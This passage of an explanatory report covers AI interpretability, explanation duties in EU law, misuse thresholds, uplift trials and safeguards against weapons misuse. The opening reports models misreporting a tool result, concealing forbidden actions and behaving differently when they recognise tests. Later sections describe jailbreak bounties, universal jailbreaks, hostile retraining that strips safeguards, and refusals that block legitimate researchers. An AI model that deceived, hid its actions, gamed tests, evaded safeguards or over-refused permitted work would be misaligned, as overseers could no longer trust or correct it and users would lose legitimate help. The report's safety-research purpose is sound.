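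Behavioural tests alone could hardly have settled that question, because the doubt was about the tests themselves. Two system cards from 2026 describe similar uses of interpretability. For Claude Opus 4.6 (February), Anthropic used circuit tracing to study cases in which the model misreported a software tool's result. It traced the false report to an answer the model had worked out before calling the tool. For Claude Mythos Preview (April), Anthropic examined rare episodes in which early versions had taken forbidden actions and covered them up. Features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active during these episodes, even where the written reasoning was ambiguous.

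In all these cases, internal analysis helped interpret behaviour that other tests had already found. The company chose the cases, had sole access to the weights and named the features. An outside auditor would need similar access to confirm the findings.

### Readable models or thorough testing

Some researchers would avoid these difficulties by keeping opaque models out of serious decisions, as Cynthia Rudin proposed in 2019 in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that an explanation cannot match an opaque model perfectly, because it would then be the same as the model and the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that matches the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody can tell which people those are.

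Rudin also disputes the claim that opaque models are more accurate. COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, can use more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant, but three rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences predicted rearrest about as well. In a 2018 competition to explain an opaque model of home loan risk, Rudin's team found that readable models came within one percentage point of the best neural networks in accuracy, and submitted a readable model instead of an explanation.

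These examples all use tables whose columns have clear meanings. Nobody has a three-rule model that reads X-rays or summarises contracts, so banning opaque models would mean giving up some valuable uses. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already accepts treatments without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, because they had good evidence that it was effective. In 2021, Ghassemi and colleagues similarly recommended rigorous testing of medical AI over explanations that may give false reassurance.

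Testing is enough only if the tests can reveal the fault. The pneumonia model would have passed a test on other records from the same hospitals, because patients with asthma had survived more often there. FINOS's *Lack of Explainability*, guidance from a financial industry group, warns that traditional validation may be insufficient for complex models. Tests of Sonnet 4.5 are a newer example of this weakness, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

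The bank should therefore use a readable model for its loans unless an opaque one is clearly more accurate on new applicants. It would lose little accuracy, and it could give every refused applicant a true reason. A hospital with a well-tested scan reader has a stronger case for using an opaque model, particularly if a doctor can check the image. Neither argument applies well to general-purpose language models, which are too large to read and have too many uses to test fully.

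### Which legal duties present methods can meet

Companies can already meet the duty to explain a decision to the person affected if the decision rests on a table of data. Even with an opaque model, a bank can change one entry in a loan application, run the model again and report the result. It can establish, without estimating, that the applicant would have got the loan with no missed payment. This leaves out much of how the model works, but it is the kind of information the Court of Justice suggested, and the applicant learns which record to check. The bank would also have to state which data it used and what the clerk decided, which requires good records more than research.

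The duty is harder to meet when a language model reads the whole application. The bank can still alter the text and run the model again, but it has far more possible changes to try, and the model may give different answers to the same text. The bank should not simply send the applicant the model's written reasons, because the judgment requires an account of the procedure and principles "actually applied" (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*), and the experiment with hints suggests that written reasoning often omits them.

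It is unclear whether Article 86 adds to this duty yet. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act generally applies from August 2026, but the requirements for systems such as the bank's apply from December 2027. The text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* postpones only parts of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But the postponed parts include the rules that define a high-risk system, so a bank could argue that no system legally counts as one until December 2027. In the meantime, an applicant can rely on the GDPR if the decision was automated. Article 86 will matter most where a clerk makes the final decision based on a model's output.

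Suppliers can probably meet Article 13 for most conventional systems with careful documentation. A deployer can interpret a risk estimate if it knows what the number means, how often similar estimates prove right and which applicants the model handles badly. The JRC expects standards to require information that lets deployers oversee a system and take corrective action. Deployers do not normally need a map of the system's features for either task. Attribution can add useful detail if the supplier has tested it on that model.

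A supplier that builds on another company's language model depends on what the developer discloses. The European Union's July 2026 amendments left Article 13 unchanged, but the amended Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier needs to comply. This requirement applies to developers of general-purpose models even if they release them under an open-source licence.

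TC260 asks for an accurate account of a system's internal reasoning. A bank that uses a formula with three weights can give one, but current methods cannot yet produce one for a large language model. A chatbot's developer can offer probes for a few known properties and circuit graphs for some short prompts, but not a complete and accurate account of how the model produced an ordinary page of text.

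## Deciding when a model could enable serious misuse

Misuse differs from failure because the model works as designed and the harm comes from what a person does with it. For example, a fraudster might run a bank's loan model on a stolen customer list. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also lists harm from misuse separately from harm caused by malfunction or unintended actions.

A developer can limit misuse by restricting what a model does or who may use it, but both also hinder legitimate use. For example, a model that refuses all questions about viruses is of little use to vaccine developers. Companies therefore keep their strictest protections for models whose misuse could be catastrophic, and they need a way to decide which models those are.

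### Which kinds of misuse count as serious

Eleven of the twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* cover biological weapons, and ten cover cyberattacks. Only six cover the full set of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

Companies disagree about whether their frameworks should set a threshold for large-scale manipulation, such as using a model to sway an election. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion, but OpenAI removed the category in April 2025 and left persuasion to its usage rules. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation to its own framework. OpenAI must still assess the risk of manipulation because it has signed the EU's code of practice, which covers it.

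Companies mostly deal with fraud and sexual abuse material in their usage policies, which list what customers may not do with any model, however weak. A company that catches a customer producing fake invoices can close the account without measuring how much the model helped. Cohere is an exception because its frontier framework covers child sexual exploitation and malware.

Frameworks distinguish serious misuse from other misuse partly by scale. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's Senate Bill 53 sets a lower bar of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If criminals used a model to defraud a million people of $2,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion but would probably not qualify, because no single fraud would come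 close to the limit.

### From a threat to a decision

As of December 2025, for example, OpenAI classified a model as having "High" biological and chemical capability if it gave novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enabled them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the person could do without the model, and OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT.

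A company with such a threshold would typically proceed as follows:

1. It describes a threat, such as a biology graduate with no weapons experience who wants to make a known pathogen.
2. It works out the least that a model would have to do for the plan to succeed, and sets the threshold there.
3. It tests the model, usually starting with written questions because they are cheap. The testers give the model useful tools and try to prevent refusals, since a model that merely declines to answer may still have the ability.
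4. If the scores are worrying, it estimates uplift by comparing people who have the model with people who do not.
5. It compares the evidence with the threshold.
6. If the model has reached the threshold, the company adds safeguards before release, or withholds the model until the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI also has a "Critical" level, at which it requires safeguards during development.

Because a model can improve between rounds of testing, Google DeepMind (2025) set alert thresholds to warn it if a model might reach a critical level before the next round. For example, if scores had been rising by ten points a round and a score of 80 indicated the critical level, the alert threshold would have to be 70.

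The evidence at step 5 is rarely conclusive. OpenAI judged in early 2025 that its deep research model, without safeguards, was "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. In July it treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the product had reached that threshold.

Anthropic had made a similar decision in May. In one of its trials, people drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon scored 63 per cent on average with Claude Opus 4 and 25 per cent with only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold, so it applied the stricter protections as a precaution. Both companies in effect required evidence that a model was below the threshold, which is much safer than waiting for proof that it was above.

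### How three companies changed their policies

Anthropic's main CBRN threshold in 2025 covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. That March, the company added a higher threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. Its policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

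OpenAI's April 2025 revision also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the risks it formally tracks, and reduced the number of risk levels from four to two. Under a new clause, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change and judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully.

In February 2025, a model reached Google DeepMind's CBRN threshold if it gave a "low-resourced actor" significant help that substantially increased the actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. The September 2025 version covers actors with low to medium resources, and a model reaches it if its help would result in additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by its size, so a model that slightly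 raised the chance of an enormous attack could meet the new test without meeting the old one. Neither version states how large the increase must be, although the February version did include a number for one kind of cyberattack threshold, which was a reduction in the attacker's costs by a factor of ten or more. The next update, in April 2026, mainly concerned misaligned models and security.

### How an uplift trial works

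In an uplift trial, researchers randomly give half the participants a model and internet access, give the other half only internet access, and set both groups the same task. If p₁ is the share who succeed with the model and p₀ the share who succeed without it, uplift is either the difference, p₁ − p₀, or the ratio, p₁/p₀.

Researchers have no agreed standard for these trials. NIST released draft guidance on evaluating uplift on 24 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 22 February 2027. Organizations also define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND uses the word for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Security Institute uses it for help to people with bad intentions, and OpenAI, which has rarely used the word, uses it for the improvement of one model over another.

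Suppose 50 people attempt a laboratory task with a model and 15 succeed, while 8 of another 50 succeed without it. The success rates are 30 and 16 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points. Chance alone could produce some of that difference, and the standard error measures how much:

SE = √(0.30 × 0.70/50 + 0.16 × 0.84/50) ≈ 0.083

The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −2 to 30 points. The true effect could plausibly be zero or large enough to almost triple the success rate. As a ratio, the estimate is 1.9, with an interval from about 0.9 to 4.

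This trial neither shows nor excludes a large effect, so the decision to add protection depends on where the burden of proof lies. A company that adds protection only when a trial demonstrates uplift will release this model without any, while a company that adds protection unless a trial excludes serious uplift will protect it. A headline such as "no significant uplift" would be accurate but misleading, and *Principles and Guidelines* recommends reporting the effect size with its uncertainty interval instead.

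A larger trial, with 200 people in each group and the same success rates, would narrow the interval to about 6 to 22 points. Researchers would need about 140 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 14 points at the usual 5 per cent significance level. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter level of 0.5 per cent for new causal claims, which would require about 235 people per group, or 470 novices in total. Few companies can run a laboratory trial of that size for weeks before each release.

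A large trial can still give misleading results if it is badly designed. If members of the internet-only group secretly use a chatbot, the measured difference between the groups shrinks. If the company updates the model halfway through, it is unclear which version the result applies to. A trial may also test the wrong thing, for example by asking participants to write a plan when the threat depends on whether they could carry it out.

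The comparison group matters as much. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot on research productivity, gave all participants a model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Comparing models with each other is a sensible way to measure progress, but it is a poor test of whether a model is dangerous because small gains can add up unnoticed. If each of five successive models raised a novice's chance of success by 30 per cent over the previous one, no single release would look alarming, but together they would raise it 3.7-fold. OpenAI avoids this problem by using a fixed 2021 baseline.

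### What trials in biology have found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of novices in a laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in summer 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work with either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. Participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy. They had 39 four-hour sessions, and their only training was in safety and in using language models.

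In the trial, 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but its uncertainty interval is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, because only nine people succeeded. If AI had doubled the success rate, the trial would probably not have detected it.

Other results suggested a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more members of the AI group reached the step. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

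The effect may have been small because laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that text cannot teach. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, which is consistent with this explanation. But Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong. For instance, the 2025 models sometimes recommended the wrong DNA fragments, while a 2026 model recommended the right ones.

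Novices were held back by bad advice as well as a lack of hands-on skill. Better models can correct the advice, even if they do little for the skill, so the 2025 result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. However, Rodriguez and colleagues measured the quality of advice, and only another laboratory trial could show how many more novices would succeed with it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

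Models already help novices substantially on tasks done entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores.

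The models alone often did better than the novices using them. This suggests that the novices were not getting all the help the models could give, so uplift could grow as users become more skilled, even if the models stay the same. Novices may also be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect, but they could check this on only one task.

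### Fixed numbers or flexible thresholds

Even a precise estimate of uplift cannot settle whether a model is too dangerous unless the company has stated how much uplift it will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the twelve published company frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining risk tolerance, the greatest risk a company is willing to accept.

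A risk tolerance combines the severity of a harm with its probability. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm but does not state what yearly chance of it would be acceptable. If 200 people a year tried to make a biological weapon and one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, there would be one attack every 50 years on average. A model that doubled the success rate would make that one every 25 years. Without a stated tolerance, a company that promises to keep risk "acceptable" could argue either that this increase is acceptable or that it is too much.

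Stelling and colleagues scored only what the documents contain, not how well the commitments would work or whether companies keep them. They also took their standard from an earlier paper that three of them had co-written. But the standard was at least partly achievable, since a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

Companies have a reasonable case for keeping thresholds flexible. In its framework, Microsoft justifies qualitative thresholds by saying that understanding of these risks is still developing and that models and contexts differ. Nobody knows how many people try to make biological weapons or how often they fail, so an exact risk tolerance could make guesses look more precise than they are. Google DeepMind acknowledged that it was unclear how far its critical levels would translate into real harm.

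Numerical thresholds can also go out of date. In 2024 the coding company Magic planned to begin full tests for dangerous abilities at a score of 50 per cent on a programming benchmark. Leading models passed that score within about a year, and programming skill is weak evidence of whether a model could help with biological weapons. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot too small for statistical conclusions, argues that watching how people use a model in the laboratory has value beyond testing a hypothesis. An observer may notice that a model helped someone get past the hardest step, which a count of completed tasks would not show.

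Critics reply that vague thresholds leave outsiders unable to predict what a company will do or tell whether it kept its commitments. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but a court would struggle to decide whether a developer had broken a promise to act when help becomes "meaningful". The EU's code goes further and requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

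Flexible thresholds are also easier to loosen under commercial pressure. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and that several companies measured risk relative to competitors. If every company may relax when another does, the least careful one can set the standard for all. A threshold set by a regulator would not loosen because a competitor had relaxed its own. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes mandatory review whenever uplift exceeds a preset ratio or a model shows a kind of ability that earlier models lacked.

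The critics have the better argument about when a company must act, but the companies have the better one about what evidence to consider. A developer could use any mix of tests and observation but publish a fixed rule for the final decision, such as adding safeguards unless the evidence rules out a doubling of novices' success rate. The threshold of two is somewhat arbitrary and could be lower for the worst weapons. Under this rule, a developer would have to add safeguards after either the trial with 50 people per group or the 2025 laboratory study, because their intervals extend to ratios of about 4 and 2.6. Developers would also have a reason to pay for larger trials, since a small one could almost never rule out a doubling.

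## Safeguards that prevent misuse

Suppose a developer has concluded that its model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and a customer asks the model how to grow one. To prevent harm, the developer can leave the relevant knowledge out of the training data, train the model to refuse, use a separate program to block the request or the answer, restrict who may use the model, watch accounts for suspicious patterns, and close accounts or report their owners. Each safeguard sometimes fails, so developers combine them.

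| Safeguard | China's framework, version 1.0 | EU code of practice | Company policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous knowledge | Exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles | Filter training data | Some developers report doing this, with few details |
| Refusal training | Cut features that people might abuse | Train the model to refuse | OpenAI: refusals that withstand attack |
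| Classifiers | Not named for weapons | Filter inputs and outputs | Anthropic: real-time classifiers |
| Identity checks and tiered access | Limit services to the user's actual setting | Admit vetted users first | OpenAI: access based on trust |
| Monitoring and enforcement | Trace the end use of systems | Monitor after release and report serious incidents | OpenAI: usage monitoring |

The EU code lists its safeguards as examples, so signatories may choose others that suit the risk. TC260 also wants systems registered once their computing and reasoning capacity passes a threshold, which it does not specify.

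### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

Nobody can trick a model into explaining something it never learned, so one safeguard is to filter dangerous material out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They first searched every document for terms linked to dangerous biology, such as "pathogen", and flagged the about 8 per cent that contained too many. For one model, they discarded every flagged document. For another, they used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

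The researchers then tested the models on weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such retraining.

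This is a large improvement but not a permanent barrier. The hostile retraining took about 17 hours on two processors, so an attacker could afford to run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to obtain than computing power, since the research dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. They also tried training models on false information about biological threats, but this did not clearly improve on filtering alone.

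Filtering training data does not stop a model from using dangerous information it finds in a document or a web search. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the warning about terrorists in version 2.0 of China's framework refers specifically to AI systems that retrieve documents. The experiment suggests that excluding weapons data from training would not remove that risk. However, a person who can find the same document with a search engine gains less from a model that retrieves it.

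Adding a method that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics made the filtered models more resistant to retrieval, but no combination withstood every attack. Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for attitudes. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a model can pick up rudeness almost anywhere, which may explain why removing toxic text has had mixed results.

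These models were small and weak even by 2025 standards, so the experiment could not test whether a much stronger model could infer some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. Filtering also takes knowledge away from vaccine researchers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful applications, in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users.

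A filter can also remove whatever its owner considers unsafe. CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, a translation of a draft Chinese standard for training data, notes that the draft's idea of safety includes both protecting people from physical harm and censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

### Refusals and classifiers

If the model has learned how to grow the pathogen, the next safeguard is training it to refuse. Developers show it harmful requests and reward it for declining. Refusal training adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, but people can often word a request so that the model answers anyway. This is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a subject. Universal jailbreaks are the greater concern for weapons because a novice would need reliable help with many steps.

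A classifier adds a second judgement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built theirs at Anthropic as follows:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics. For example, it permitted explaining high-school chemistry and forbade explaining how to purify restricted chemicals.
2. A language model wrote requests and answers for each topic, and software reworded and translated them to add variety.
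3. The researchers trained one classifier to read requests and another to read answers as the model wrote them. If the score passes a cutoff, the system stops the answer partway through.

Researchers tested a prototype safeguard by inviting 405 people to attack it, with rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. When answers had to be about as detailed as an unprotected model's, the most successful participant got answers to six questions, using several jailbreaks. But the prototype would have refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

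Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version, covering only chemical weapons, and tested it automatically on attacks that were not in its training data. It blocked 95 per cent of them, compared with 14 per cent for a model with refusal training alone. It refused an additional 0.38 per cent of ordinary conversations and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent.

The two results apply to different systems, though they are often quoted together. People spent thousands of hours attacking the version that refused almost half of all traffic, while the practical version faced only automated attacks. The researchers kept only attacks that worked on a model without safety training, so the 14 per cent figure does not mean that an ordinary model answers most harmful requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bounty programme found one universal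 jailbreak against the first generation.

### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation needed to screen conversations by using a probe on the model's internal activity. The probe checks every conversation and passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier. The larger classifier evaluates the answer together with the request, because an answer that looks harmless alone may be harmful in context. The final score combines the outputs of the probe and the larger classifier.

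The researchers compared the new system with their own version of the first-generation design. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if an attack produced answers with at least half the normal detail on more than five of eight questions.

| | First-generation design | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts by human testers | 695,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities found | 13 | 1 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.005 |
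| Ordinary traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.050% |
| Extra computation, relative to first generation | 100 | 3.5 |

The saving in computation is the clearest gain. Anthropic puts the remaining overhead at roughly 1 per cent. The evidence for greater security is weaker. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and there would still have been about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also advertises an 87 per cent fall in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, but the 0.38 per cent baseline comes from the 2025 study. Compared with the first-generation design in the table, refusals fell by about a third.

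No tester found a universal jailbreak against the finished system in more than 1,700 hours. However, Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks against an intermediate version.

### Why most alarms are false

Harmful requests are so rare that even a very accurate classifier mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose a company receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. It raises 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms are true.

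In general, if a share π of requests is harmful, and the classifier flags a share *t* of harmful requests and *f* of harmless ones, the share of alarms that are real is

tπ / [tπ + f(1 − π)]

Catching more harmful requests would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, which would still be about 1 per cent if the classifier caught all 100. For half the alarms to be real, the company would have to reduce wrong flags from one in 1,000 harmless requests to about one in 105,000.

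How the company should respond to an alarm therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Blocking the answer is reasonable for the most dangerous subjects, because it stops 95 of the 100 harmful requests and inconveniences one harmless user in 1,000. Closing every flagged account would be indefensible, because the company would be wrong more than 99 times out of 100.

Human review is more accurate but labour-intensive. At five minutes per alarm, 10,095 alarms take about 840 hours. If the 10 million requests were a single day's traffic, the company would need more than 100 full-time reviewers. A second automatic check makes the workload manageable. If it kept 95 per cent of the true alarms and only 1 per cent of the false ones, about 90 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones would remain, which one reviewer could check in about two working days. This works only if the second check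 makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and larger classifier made fairly independent errors, which is one reason for combining them.

Review also intrudes on customers' privacy. Without the second check, staff would read 10,000 innocent conversations to find 95 harmful ones, and the innocent ones could include medical questions or unpublished research. The second check reduces this intrusion by staff a hundredfold, although software still reads everything. A company can protect privacy further by hiding customers' names from reviewers and recording who opens each conversation.

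### Identity checks and tiered access

A company can treat a request differently if it knows who sent it. The same question about a software flaw may come from the engineer who has to repair it or from a criminal. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) sets out three levels of access for security professionals. Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, but vetted customers face fewer blocks and can use Claude Mythos 5.1 at every level of the programme.

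OpenAI divides its equivalent, Daybreak, into tiers called Blue and Red. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that applicants must pass a government ID check and that, since September 2026, individual members have had to log in with a physical security key or return to standard access. Without the key requirement, a criminal who stole a vetted engineer's password would gain the engineer's privileges.

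Biology has similar arrangements. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced in May 2026 that vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence could use its biology model, GPT-Rosalind.

Vetting establishes customers' identities more reliably than their intentions. An honest laboratory may employ someone who intends to misuse a model, and OpenAI does not expect its identity and professional checks to prevent all misuse. Companies therefore still have to monitor what vetted customers do.

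### Account monitoring and enforcement

Monitoring means looking for patterns across many requests. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 500,000 accounts that send 20 each, and five accounts send all the harmful ones. If the company reviews only accounts with at least three flagged requests, it will almost certainly find all five. If false alarms fell at random, fewer than one innocent account, on average, would reach three flagged requests.

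But false alarms fall mostly on people whose work resembles misuse. Suppose 1,000 of the accounts belong to virologists and the classifier wrongly flags 5 per cent of their requests. About 75 of these virologists will reach three flags, so reviewers will see roughly 15 innocent scientists for every malicious user. That is far better than 10,095 separate alarms. Identity checks and monitoring work better together, because a company that already knows an account belongs to a virology laboratory can interpret its flags much more easily.

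Once reviewers confirm misuse, the company can close the account, warn the victims, inform the authorities and go to court. OpenAI's contract for trusted cybersecurity access reserves all available legal remedies. It also requires most customers to cover claims that others bring against OpenAI because of misused credentials, without the usual limit on liability. These terms give a legitimate security firm a strong reason to supervise its staff, but they will do little to deter a criminal using a false name.

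Monitoring often works only after some harm has occurred. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic closed the accounts and notified those affected, but a few of the intrusions had already succeeded. A banned user can also move to another company's model, where the first company's records are no help. TC260 calls for tracing the end use of AI systems, which is broader than monitoring by one company, but version 1.0 of its framework does not explain how to do it.

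### What independent tests have found

Independent testers find that safeguards have improved greatly at some companies and very little at others. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same automated attacks on four leading models in July 2026 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three-quarters of harmful requests in a given subject.

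| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects; $24 for cyberattacks alone |

Developers could close much of this gap with existing methods, because every weakness FAR.AI found is of a known type that other companies already have defences against. Similarly, the UK's AI Security Institute attributes most of the variation between systems to how much effort companies put into their safeguards, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

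The costs are estimates for an attacker with little skill, and FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of successful attacks on some models about tenfold. More skilled testers at the AI Security Institute have found universal jailbreaks in every system they have tested, although finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic's testing the month before found none in 1,700 hours, but that doesn't show that none exist. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's testers needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot that spring.

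These tests may understate how well a whole system prevents misuse. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that current evaluations focus on the model's own safeguards and leave out some other protections, such as access controls and monitoring after release. An ordinary customer who spent six hours attacking a chatbot might lose the account before succeeding. If someone is monitoring use, raising the time an attack takes from minutes to hours is therefore useful even if every safeguard eventually fails.

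### The cost to legitimate researchers

The average refusal rate can be low even when one group of users is refused often. At 0.05 per cent, the 2026 system would refuse 5,000 of 10 million requests. If biologists sent 50,000 of those requests and received all the refusals, one in ten of their requests would be refused.

The studies suggest that refusals concentrate in this way, though they do not show by how much. In the 2025 experiment, the increase in false alarms was more noticeable for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. Widening the classifiers from chemical weapons to all four kinds of weapon also raised the share of traffic wrongly refused, to about 1.74 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers they compared it with.

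Cybersecurity safeguards block some legitimate work, partly by design. Anthropic describes the safeguards on its general models as conservative and says it is still working to reduce false alarms for programmers writing secure code. A programmer who cannot get help finding a flaw may leave it for an attacker to discover. A researcher who meets repeated refusals may switch to a model with weaker safeguards, which reduces the protection the refusals were meant to provide.

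Gleave explains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that people who test safeguards by trying to obtain harmful output break developers' usage rules, even when they intend to report the weakness, and that legal protections for security research may not clearly apply to them. A company that bans these testers loses useful information about its own product.

GovAI recommends that companies publish their false-alarm rates on harmless prompts and create trusted-access programmes for vetted scientists, with extra oversight where they relax restrictions. This seems the best available compromise, but its benefits will depend on who can pass the vetting. A large university can easily prove its identity and purpose, but a student, an independent security researcher or a small laboratory in a poorer country may find this much harder, even if their project is equally legitimate.

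### Why open weights remove most safeguards

Most of these safeguards work only while the developer controls the computer that runs the model. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it privately without classifiers, identity checks or monitoring. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing. *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the nonprofit that led the filtering study, argues that refusal training and input filters can plausibly work only when people use a model through the developer's own service.

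After a model's weights are released, the remaining safeguards are mainly the choice of training data and any changes to the weights that resist retraining. A developer can add licence terms against misuse, but it usually cannot see who breaks them. Controls outside AI also remain, such as checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA. The University of Oxford notes in its announcement of the filtering study that nobody can recall a released model, so the developer cannot correct a mistake by withdrawing it.

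Open models are also close behind closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that the leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Safeguards on a closed model may therefore delay access to a given level of hacking ability by only about half a year.

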